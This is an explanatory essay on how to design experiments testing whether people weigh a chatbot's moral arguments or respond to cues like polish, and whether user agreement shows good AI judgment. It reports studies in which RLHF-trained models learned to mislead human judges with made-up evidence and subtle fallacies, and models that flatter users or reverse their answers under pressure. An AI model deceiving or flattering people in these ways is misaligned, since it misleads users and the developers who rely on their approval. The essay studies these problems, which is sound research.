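In the main experiment, participants judge each case from 0 to 100, read a text from the same chatbot and judge the case again. The experimenter chooses the text's conclusion, its strength and one cue at random. If the cue is polish, for example, the text gives the same reasons in either smooth, orderly prose or plain, slightly awkward prose. She varies only one cue because if polish, length and confidence changed together, she couldn't tell which had mattered.

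She also encourages a random half of the participants to think harder, for example by telling them they will have to explain their judgments to another participant. Extra time alone may not be enough, since the Czech students may have spent their two minutes just waiting. Any attention checks should come before the text, because excluding people who later misremember the advice could leave the groups unequal, as may have happened in the footbridge experiment.

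The experiment needs two more groups. One reads a bare recommendation, padded to the arguments' length with the kind of neutral filler Landes and colleagues used. The other judges each case twice without advice. Suppose people drift 3 points toward keeping the diaries when they reconsider. Arguments for keeping them will then look 3 points more effective than they are, and arguments for burning them 3 points less effective. Averaging the effects for the two conclusions cancels out the drift, but the experimenter needs the group without advice to interpret either effect separately.

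Giving a first judgment may commit people to it and make them harder to persuade. Researchers could test this by having a random subset of participants skip the first judgment.

### An invented result

The numbers in this example are invented. They show how many points people moved, on average, toward the conclusion the chatbot argued for.

| Argument | Polished | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 9 | 6 |
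| Weak | 7 | 4 |

Strong arguments moved people 7.5 points on average and weak ones 5.5, a strength effect of 2 points. Polished texts moved people 8 points and plain ones 5, a cue effect of 3 points. The strength effect is the same for polished and plain texts, so polish didn't make the flaws harder or easier to notice.

Suppose the bare recommendation, in plain prose, moved people 5 points. The strong plain argument then added 1 point to that effect, and the weak one subtracted 1. If the bare recommendation had moved people only 1 point, even the weak argument would have added 3, which would mean readers gave a flawed argument a good deal of credit. The strength effect would be 2 points in both cases.

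These figures don't show that polish matters more to people than reasons do, because the size of each effect depends on how bad the experimenter made the weak arguments and how clumsy she made the plain prose. If the weak arguments had a more obvious flaw, the strength effect might have been 6. She should therefore report how far apart the raters placed the versions in strength and in polish.

To analyse the full experiment, she can fit this regression to the data from everyone who read an argument:

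y_ij = β0 + β1 S_ij + β2 C_ij + β3 T_i + β4 S_ij C_ij + β5 S_ij T_i + β6 C_ij T_i + u_i + v_j + w_j S_ij + e_ij

Here y_ij is how far person i moved toward the chatbot's conclusion on dilemma j. S is +0.5 for a strong argument and −0.5 for a weak one, C is +0.5 for polished prose and −0.5 for plain, and T is +0.5 for people she encouraged to think and −0.5 for the others.

| Coefficient | Meaning |
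|---|---|
| β0 | The average movement across all these conditions |
| β1 | The strength effect |
| β2 | The cue effect |
| β3 | How much further people moved when encouraged to think |
| β4 | How much larger the strength effect was in polished prose than in plain |
| β5 | How much larger the strength effect was among people encouraged to think |
| β6 | How much larger the cue effect was among people encouraged to think |

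In the invented data, β0 is 6.5, β1 is 2, β2 is 3 and β4 is 0. For a strong, polished argument, the equation gives 6.5 + 1 + 1.5 = 9, as in the table. The elaboration likelihood model predicts a positive β5 and a negative β6.

The remaining terms allow for differences between people and between dilemmas. Some people change their minds more readily than others (u_i), and some dilemmas are easier to shift people on (v_j). The strength effect may also be larger in some dilemmas than in others (w_j), and e_ij is whatever variation is left. Statisticians call u, v and w random effects because they treat the people and dilemmas as samples from larger populations. According to *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*, a researcher who treats only the participants this way risks conclusions that hold only for the particular materials used. (A fuller model would let the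 cue effect vary between dilemmas too, and add a term for all three factors together.)

If the experimenter coded S, C and T as 0 and 1 instead, β1 would be the effect of strength only for plain prose among people she hadn't encouraged to think. Researchers often mistake such a coefficient for an average effect.

### How many people and how many dilemmas

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two groups, a study needs about 16/d² people in each, where d is the difference divided by the standard deviation. The blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains that 80 percent power requires the true effect to be 2.8 standard errors. With n people per group, the standard error of the difference is the standard deviation times √(2/n), so n must be 2 × 2.8²/d², or about 15.7/d².

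If people's shifts have a standard deviation of 25 points, a strength effect of 2 points gives a d of 0.08, so the experiment needs 16/0.08², or 2,500, people per group. Everyone who reads a strong argument counts as one group, whether the prose is polished or plain, so the experiment can estimate both the strength effect and the cue effect from the same 5,000 people. The bare-recommendation and no-advice groups need additional people.

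Finding out whether thinking increases the strength effect takes many more people than detecting the average effect, because the standard error of an interaction is twice as large. Suppose the strength effect is 3 points among people encouraged to think and 1 point among the others. The 2-point difference equals the average effect, but detecting it takes four times as many people, about 20,000. If the effects were 2.5 and 1.5 points, detecting the 1-point difference would take 16 times as many people as detecting the average effect, about 80,000. With only 5,000 people, there would be a 10 percent chance of detecting that smaller difference, and significant estimates would on average be more than three times too large.

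To show an interaction, the experimenter has to test whether the strength effect differs between the half of the sample encouraged to think and the other half. Finding a significant effect in the first half but not in the second isn't enough, because two nearly equal effects can easily fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold.

Asking each person about several dilemmas is a better way to save money. If everyone judges four dilemmas, and a person's shifts on any two of them correlate at 0.2, about 1,000 people per group give as precise an estimate as 2,500 per group who judge one each. If each person reads two strong arguments and two weak ones, about 1,000 people in total are enough, because differences in how readily people change their minds cancel out. But people who read both kinds may notice the flaws in the weak arguments more easily than they would when using a chatbot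 normally.

These calculations assume that the strength effect is the same in every dilemma. If it varies, adding participants raises statistical power only up to a limit, as the abstract of *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* explains. Suppose the effect averages 2 points but has a standard deviation of 3 points between dilemmas. With six dilemmas, the choice of dilemmas alone gives the average a standard error of 3/√6, or about 1.2 points. Even with a million participants, the experimenter would have less than a one-in-three chance of detecting the average effect. With 20 dilemmas, her chance could reach about 80 percent if she had enough participants.

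In *Stimulus Plots*, Simonsohn (2025) disagrees with the usual advice to use dozens of cases. He thinks five to ten can often be enough if researchers choose them to rule out other explanations and show the result for each one. With two colleagues, he reanalysed a study of whether people find it more acceptable to reveal someone's secret misdeed when it was intentional. On average they did, but nearly half of the 20 pairs of stories showed no effect. The largest effect came from a pair about a man who had cut himself, on purpose in one story and while chopping vegetables in the other. Participants may have wanted to get him help rather than have him punished.

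An average over all 20 stories would have hidden this. Similarly, a plot of the results for each dilemma might show that most of the strength effect came from pairs like "died" and "moved", where the versions differ in emotion. If the experimenter tested only a few dilemmas, though, she could claim only that argument strength mattered in those cases, and would need a larger and more varied set to claim that it matters in moral questions generally.

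### Showing that strength makes no difference

If the strength effect isn't statistically significant, it may be zero, or the experiment may have been too small to find it. To support a claim that strength makes no meaningful difference, the experimenter needs an equivalence test. Before collecting data, she chooses the smallest effect that would matter, say 2 points. She then tests whether the effect is reliably above −2 and below +2, which she can do by checking whether its entire 90 percent confidence interval lies between those limits.

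With 2,500 people per group and a standard deviation of 25, the interval extends about 1.2 points on either side of the estimate. An estimate of 0.3 would give an interval from −0.9 to 1.5, so she could conclude that any strength effect was smaller than 2 points. An estimate of 1 would give an interval from −0.2 to 2.2, and she would need more data to tell whether strength mattered or whether its effect was smaller than 2 points. Even if strength had no effect, she would have only about a three-in-four chance of showing that any effect was smaller than 2 points.

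A result near zero is also hard to interpret unless the arguments really differed in strength. If the philosophers could barely tell the versions apart, participants who responded to them equally would have made no mistake.

### Why a reader accepted a flawed argument

Someone who accepts the flawed argument for burning the diaries may have ignored the reasons, or may have followed them and missed the problem with the dates. Her judgment shifts the same way in both cases, so the experimenter needs other measures to tell them apart.

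A researcher could ask people to list the thoughts they had while reading. A comment like "but the letters are from before the diaries" is good evidence that someone checked the argument, though the absence of such a comment is weaker evidence that they didn't. Being asked can make people think harder, so the request should come after the second judgment, even though some people will by then be inventing reasons for an answer they have already given.

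A more direct measure is to ask readers whether anything is wrong with the argument and, if so, what. This shows whether they can find the flaw, but not whether they looked for it before being asked. The experimenter has to ask people who read strong arguments too, because a reader who objects to everything will seem to have found the flaw in a weak one. Asking what the problem is also helps separate readers who understood it from those who just disliked the conclusion.

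She could then point out the flaw and ask for a third judgment. People who relied on the argument should move back toward their first answer, while people who deferred to the recommendation have less reason to. But the correction is also a confident new message, and it may lower people's trust in the chatbot. She should therefore give some readers a mistaken criticism of a strong argument, written in the same style. If they move back just as far, they may be following whatever they read last, as many of the cadets seem to have done when their adviser changed its recommendation.

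Judgments about a new case avoid some of these problems, because the question doesn't hint that anything was wrong with the argument. Suppose participants later read about another family in Maya's position, except that a flood has destroyed the grandmother's letters. Someone who accepted the strong argument because the letters cover the same years should be less willing to burn this family's diaries, while someone who remembers only that the chatbot favoured burning has no reason to treat the two families differently. Some people would think of the letters without help, so the experimenter should look for a larger difference between the two families among participants who read the argument than among those who read only the recommendation.

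This would show that readers understood the reason and could apply it, but not that they had checked it. People who missed the flaw about the earlier years would still have learned that letters can make up for the loss of diaries, so they might handle the flood case well.

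## What acceptance shows about the AI's judgment

Suppose a developer finds that most people who discuss a moral problem with its chatbot end up agreeing with the chatbot, and presents this as a sign that the chatbot judges well. This is the argument from endorsement:

1. People who read the AI's reasons came to agree with it.
2. People agree more readily with better reasons.
3. So their agreement is evidence that the AI judged well.

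The developer can check the first premise by asking for people's judgments before and after the conversation, as long as she also records what the chatbot first recommended. A conversation can end in agreement because the chatbot gave way. According to *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking a model "Are you sure?" changed its answer in 4 to 11 percent of cases, although the question gives it no new information. If the chatbot advises Nora to tell Dan's brother, then switches to recommending silence when she asks this, it hasn't persuaded her, because she favoured silence all along.

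Inferring an AI's good judgment from people's agreement depends mostly on the claim that people agree more readily with better reasons. If they agreed just as readily with bad ones, the developer would learn nothing from their agreement. For moral arguments, there is little evidence for this claim. The better argument about Julie and Mark had at most a small advantage in the Czech experiments, and the footbridge and laptop experiments didn't compare sound AI arguments with subtly flawed ones.

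### What one reader's agreement is worth

A likelihood ratio can measure how strongly someone's agreement supports the view that an argument was strong:

Likelihood ratio = P(accepts | strong argument) / P(accepts | weak argument)

Assume for simplicity that a reader either accepts the chatbot's conclusion or doesn't. Suppose that 60 percent of readers accept it after a strong argument and 50 percent after a weak one (these figures are invented). Acceptance is then 1.2 times as likely after a strong argument as after a weak one. If the developer initially thought the argument was equally likely to be strong or weak, one reader's acceptance should raise her odds that it is strong from 1 to 1 to 1.2 to 1, which is a probability of 1.2/2.2, or about 55 percent.

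The same 10-point difference can be stronger or weaker evidence than this, depending on how persuasive the chatbot is overall. The figures in this table are also invented, and the last two columns assume that she starts from even odds.

| Accept strong argument | Accept weak argument | Ratio | Chance it was strong if a reader accepts | Chance it was strong if a reader refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
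| 15% | 5% | 3.0 | 75% | 47% |
| 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 55% | 44% |
| 95% | 85% | 1.1 | 53% | 25% |

When a chatbot persuades nearly everyone, a person's agreement is weak evidence about the quality of the chatbot's judgment. Refusal is much stronger evidence, so the developer would learn more from the few people who weren't persuaded than from everyone else.

She also has to infer that the conclusion is right from the strength of the argument, and a strong argument can have a wrong conclusion, as it did when Dan forgot to mention his doctor's advice. Suppose the chatbot finds a strong argument for 80 percent of the right conclusions it defends and 60 percent of the wrong ones. If readers accept 60 percent of strong arguments and 50 percent of weak ones, they will accept 58 percent of its right conclusions and 56 percent of its wrong ones. The ratio is now 1.04, so one person's agreement raises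 the chance that the conclusion is right from 50 to 51 percent.

### When many people agree

The developer might reply that she has thousands of users, and that weak evidence adds up. If ten readers accepted the argument and their responses were independent, she could multiply their ratios. Ten ratios of 1.2 multiply to about 6.2, which would raise the chance that the argument was strong from 50 to 86 percent.

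But readers who respond to the same cue aren't independent. Suppose that in plain prose, strong arguments persuade 60 percent of readers and weak ones persuade 50 percent, and that polished prose adds 10 points to each. An argument that 60 percent of readers accept could then be either strong and plain or weak and polished. Another million readers would make the 60 percent figure more precise, but the developer still wouldn't know which kind of argument it was.

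A reader can see whether the text is polished. But to correct for the polish, she has to know how much polish and strength each add to acceptance, so she needs an experiment with matched arguments.

### A chatbot and a newspaper ethicist

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral questions in The Ethicist, a New York Times column. In a study by Dillion and colleagues (2025), 900 Americans rated advice on 50 dilemmas from the column, some of it by Appiah and some by OpenAI's GPT-4o. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. The ratings did not differ significantly only for nuance.

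Both advisers answered the same questions, and the researchers didn't tell participants that some of the advice came from an AI. But GPT-4o used more moral and positive language, which The Decoder reports could partly explain its higher ratings. The Decoder mentions no attempt to match the texts for length. The advisers also chose their own recommendations, so a participant could have preferred GPT-4o's answer just because she liked its conclusion.

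People can often guess the source of a text even when it is hidden. In *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), 153 people read justifications written by humans and by two early OpenAI models. They identified the source correctly 64 percent of the time with one model and 71 percent with the other, and they agreed less with judgments they believed an AI had made. Text length and typos predicted what people believed about the source, but not whether they agreed. (The abstract overstates this by describing such features as influencing both.) If Dillion and colleagues' participants had the same bias, it would have lowered GPT-4o's ratings, so the model's real lead may have been larger.

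Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, tried to make the AI's style more like Appiah's by giving GPT-4 one of his replies as an example. GPT-4 then answered 20 questions from his column. The questions all appeared after GPT-4's release, so it is unlikely to have seen them during training, whereas GPT-4o may have seen some of the columns in Dillion and colleagues' study. The raters were online participants, business students, and a small panel of clergy and ethics scholars. They rated the AI's advice 0.11 points more useful than Appiah's on a seven-point scale (95 percent interval −0.26 to 0.48). When they had to choose between the two answers, they picked the AI's 57 percent of the time.

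GPT-4o had a clear lead in the earlier study, but the second study's result was close to a tie. The matched style may have contributed, but the second study also used an older model, different questions and a different scale. A sample of Appiah's writing might also have taught GPT-4 something about how he reasons. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that their participants judged the substance and delivery of the advice together, and call for research that separates the two.

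In a larger experiment with the same questions, Meincke and colleagues found that people chose the AI's advice 53.7 percent of the time when they didn't know the source of either answer, and 46.8 percent when they did. Knowing the sources therefore changed which adviser the majority preferred, although the advice was the same.

An earlier study prompted a similar dispute. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) found that people who didn't know the source rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those written by university undergraduates. The title of a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the higher ratings to style.

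The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that crowds are the right judges. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, he points out that a quick reader might have trouble accepting an answer Appiah has thought about for a long time. This is a good reason not to treat the ratings as a measure of correctness, but it doesn't show that Appiah's answers were better. The small expert panel in Meincke and colleagues' study didn't reliably prefer his answers either.

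These ratings also measure approval, not acceptance. In the footbridge experiment, people rated advice as more plausible when it came with an argument, but they didn't follow it any more often. Dillion and colleagues' result is good evidence that people like GPT-4o's moral advice, but weak evidence that GPT-4o judges better than Appiah.

### Training a model to win approval

The argument from endorsement gets weaker when developers use approval to train the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer trains the original model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people rate answers partly on their reasoning and partly on their polish, training will favour both, and polish may be easier to improve. In the invented experiment of the previous section, polishing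 a text moved readers 3 points further and repairing its argument moved them 2, so a model trained on those readers' responses would gain more from polish.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what such training does on questions with known answers. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write computer programs, then had people judge the models' responses to 250 questions of each kind. On the passage questions, the model chose one of two answers and argued for it, and people had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked.

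After training, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward, while the number of correct answers barely changed. For the reading questions, with a reward model based on human judgments of similar arguments, the share of wrong answers that people approved rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent. For programs, it rose from 29.6 to 47.9 percent.

These figures put a limit on what approval could show. Even if people had approved every correct answer to the reading questions, the likelihood ratio for an approval after training would have been at most 100/65.1, or about 1.5. Before training, it could have been as high as 2.4. (This is only a rough guide, because Wen and colleagues calculated the rates from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.)

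The training changed the content of the arguments as well as their style. The model for the reading questions made up evidence both before and after training, but people found the made-up evidence more convincing afterward. The model also contradicted itself less when it defended wrong answers, and it replaced obvious fallacies with subtle ones. People used the full three minutes whether they saw the model before or after its training, so they may have weighed the reasons as well as they could and still missed the flaws. A chatbot trained on approval of its moral advice might likewise stop giving absurd reasons and start giving subtly flawed ones, such as arguments that use "free" in two senses.

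Both models were small even by the standards of 2024, and people given more than three minutes might have caught more of the errors. But later work suggests that the problem persists. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes research in which people's ratings favoured answers that matched their own beliefs, and other research in which models supported either side of a moral conflict, depending on whose perspective they were given. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. In a small check for *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), three of the researchers rated GPT-4o's replies to 20 Reddit posts higher than the most popular human comments on every measure of quality, but also found them more sycophantic.

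This would be a serious problem for moral advice. Nora might describe her situation to a chatbot and hear that she should tell Dan's brother, while Dan describes the same situation and hears that she should keep quiet. If both agree with the chatbot, its developer will count two successes, although at least one answer must be wrong.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correct answers instead of approval, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. A developer can't do the same for Nora's question, because there is no agreed list of correct answers to moral dilemmas.

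### Adding an opponent

Debate is one proposal for making human judges harder to fool. In the version Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Someone who reads only the argument that Maya should burn the diaries because the family has letters from "the earlier years" might miss the flaw, but an opposing AI would have a strong incentive to point it out.

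*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews mixed evidence on whether debate improves people's judgments. In early experiments, short debates didn't help people answer questions about long texts. Debates worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. When debaters had no extra information, judges who read a debate didn't consistently do better than judges who answered the question without one.

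Carro and colleagues ran an experiment in which two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose which of two statements was true, read one debate and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent (p = 0.028). With a single AI adviser that argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

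These figures also give likelihood ratios. When two statements are equally likely to be true, the odds that a judge has picked the true one are the judge's accuracy divided by their error rate. These odds were about 1.4 (57.6/42.4) after a debate and about 0.95 after advice from a single AI, so people's choices after that advice were no more accurate than a coin toss.

The debate result is less impressive than it looks. The percentages imply that only about 90 people read a debate in this condition, so 57.6 percent is not reliably better than guessing. The group also happened to start well below 50 percent, which left it more room to improve than the people with a single adviser had. Debate probably does help, since a separate group reached 63 percent after reading debates and before discussing them with each other. But the benefit is likely to be modest, and the comparison with a single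 adviser needs a larger sample.

The experiment also tested panels of AI judges, and the results fit the point about crowds that share a cue. Increasing a panel from three to seven judges did not detectably change its accuracy. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels that mixed several models from 58 to 64 percent, but did not help panels of seven copies of one model. Copies of a model probably share its weaknesses, so a seventh copy adds little information to the first six.

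Researchers running a debate about Nora's dilemma couldn't score the verdicts this way. If most judges sided with the debater arguing that she should tell, it could be because that debater was right, wrote better, or spoke last. (Carro and colleagues had their debaters write simultaneously because judges in earlier work had favoured the second speaker.) The researchers could still test whether an opponent helps readers notice planted flaws, since they would know where the flaws are. If it does, agreement after a debate would be better evidence that an argument is strong, though it wouldn't prove that the answer is right.

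### In defence of agreement

In defense of the argument from endorsement, agreement could be informative even if nobody weighed the reasons, because cues often go along with quality, as in the example of the confident chatbot. If careful arguments tend to be well written, readers who respond to good writing will tend to agree with good arguments. But training for approval threatens this connection, because a model that has learned to write well about everything will also write well when it is wrong.

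It can also be reasonable to follow a chatbot because of its good record. But a user's agreement is then evidence of that record, which the developer could examine directly. If she counts both the record and the user's trust in it as evidence, she counts the same thing twice. It's also hard to say what a good record of moral advice would be, since users may remember advice as right because they liked it.

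The best defence of treating acceptance as evidence is that readers may reject bad arguments even if they don't reward good ones. In the laptop experiment, people turned against the advice when its reasons were absurd. Suppose, to use invented figures again, that 60 percent of readers accept a sound argument, 57 percent a subtly flawed one and 10 percent an absurd one. Acceptance is then good evidence that an argument isn't absurd, because readers are six times as likely to accept a sound argument as an absurd one. But it is very weak evidence that the argument is sound rather than subtly flawed, because that ratio is only 1.05. The value of acceptance therefore depends on what kind of bad arguments the AI tends to produce, and Wen and colleagues' results suggest that training for approval replaces obvious mistakes with subtle ones.

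A developer could get better evidence about the AI's judgment by first testing readers on arguments with planted flaws and keeping only the readers who usually found the flaws. Their agreement with the AI's argument would be even stronger evidence if they came from both sides of the moral question, because then a shared opinion about the conclusion couldn't explain why they all accepted it.

Even careful readers can miss faults that appear only when someone compares a model's answers across cases. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which language models tended to favour inaction and to answer "no" more often than "yes", even when the situation was logically identical. Suppose a chatbot answers "no" when Nora asks whether she should tell Dan's brother the secret, and "no" again when she asks whether she should keep it from him. Each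 answer could come with a sensible argument, and a reader who saw only one could not tell that the chatbot had also argued for the opposite.
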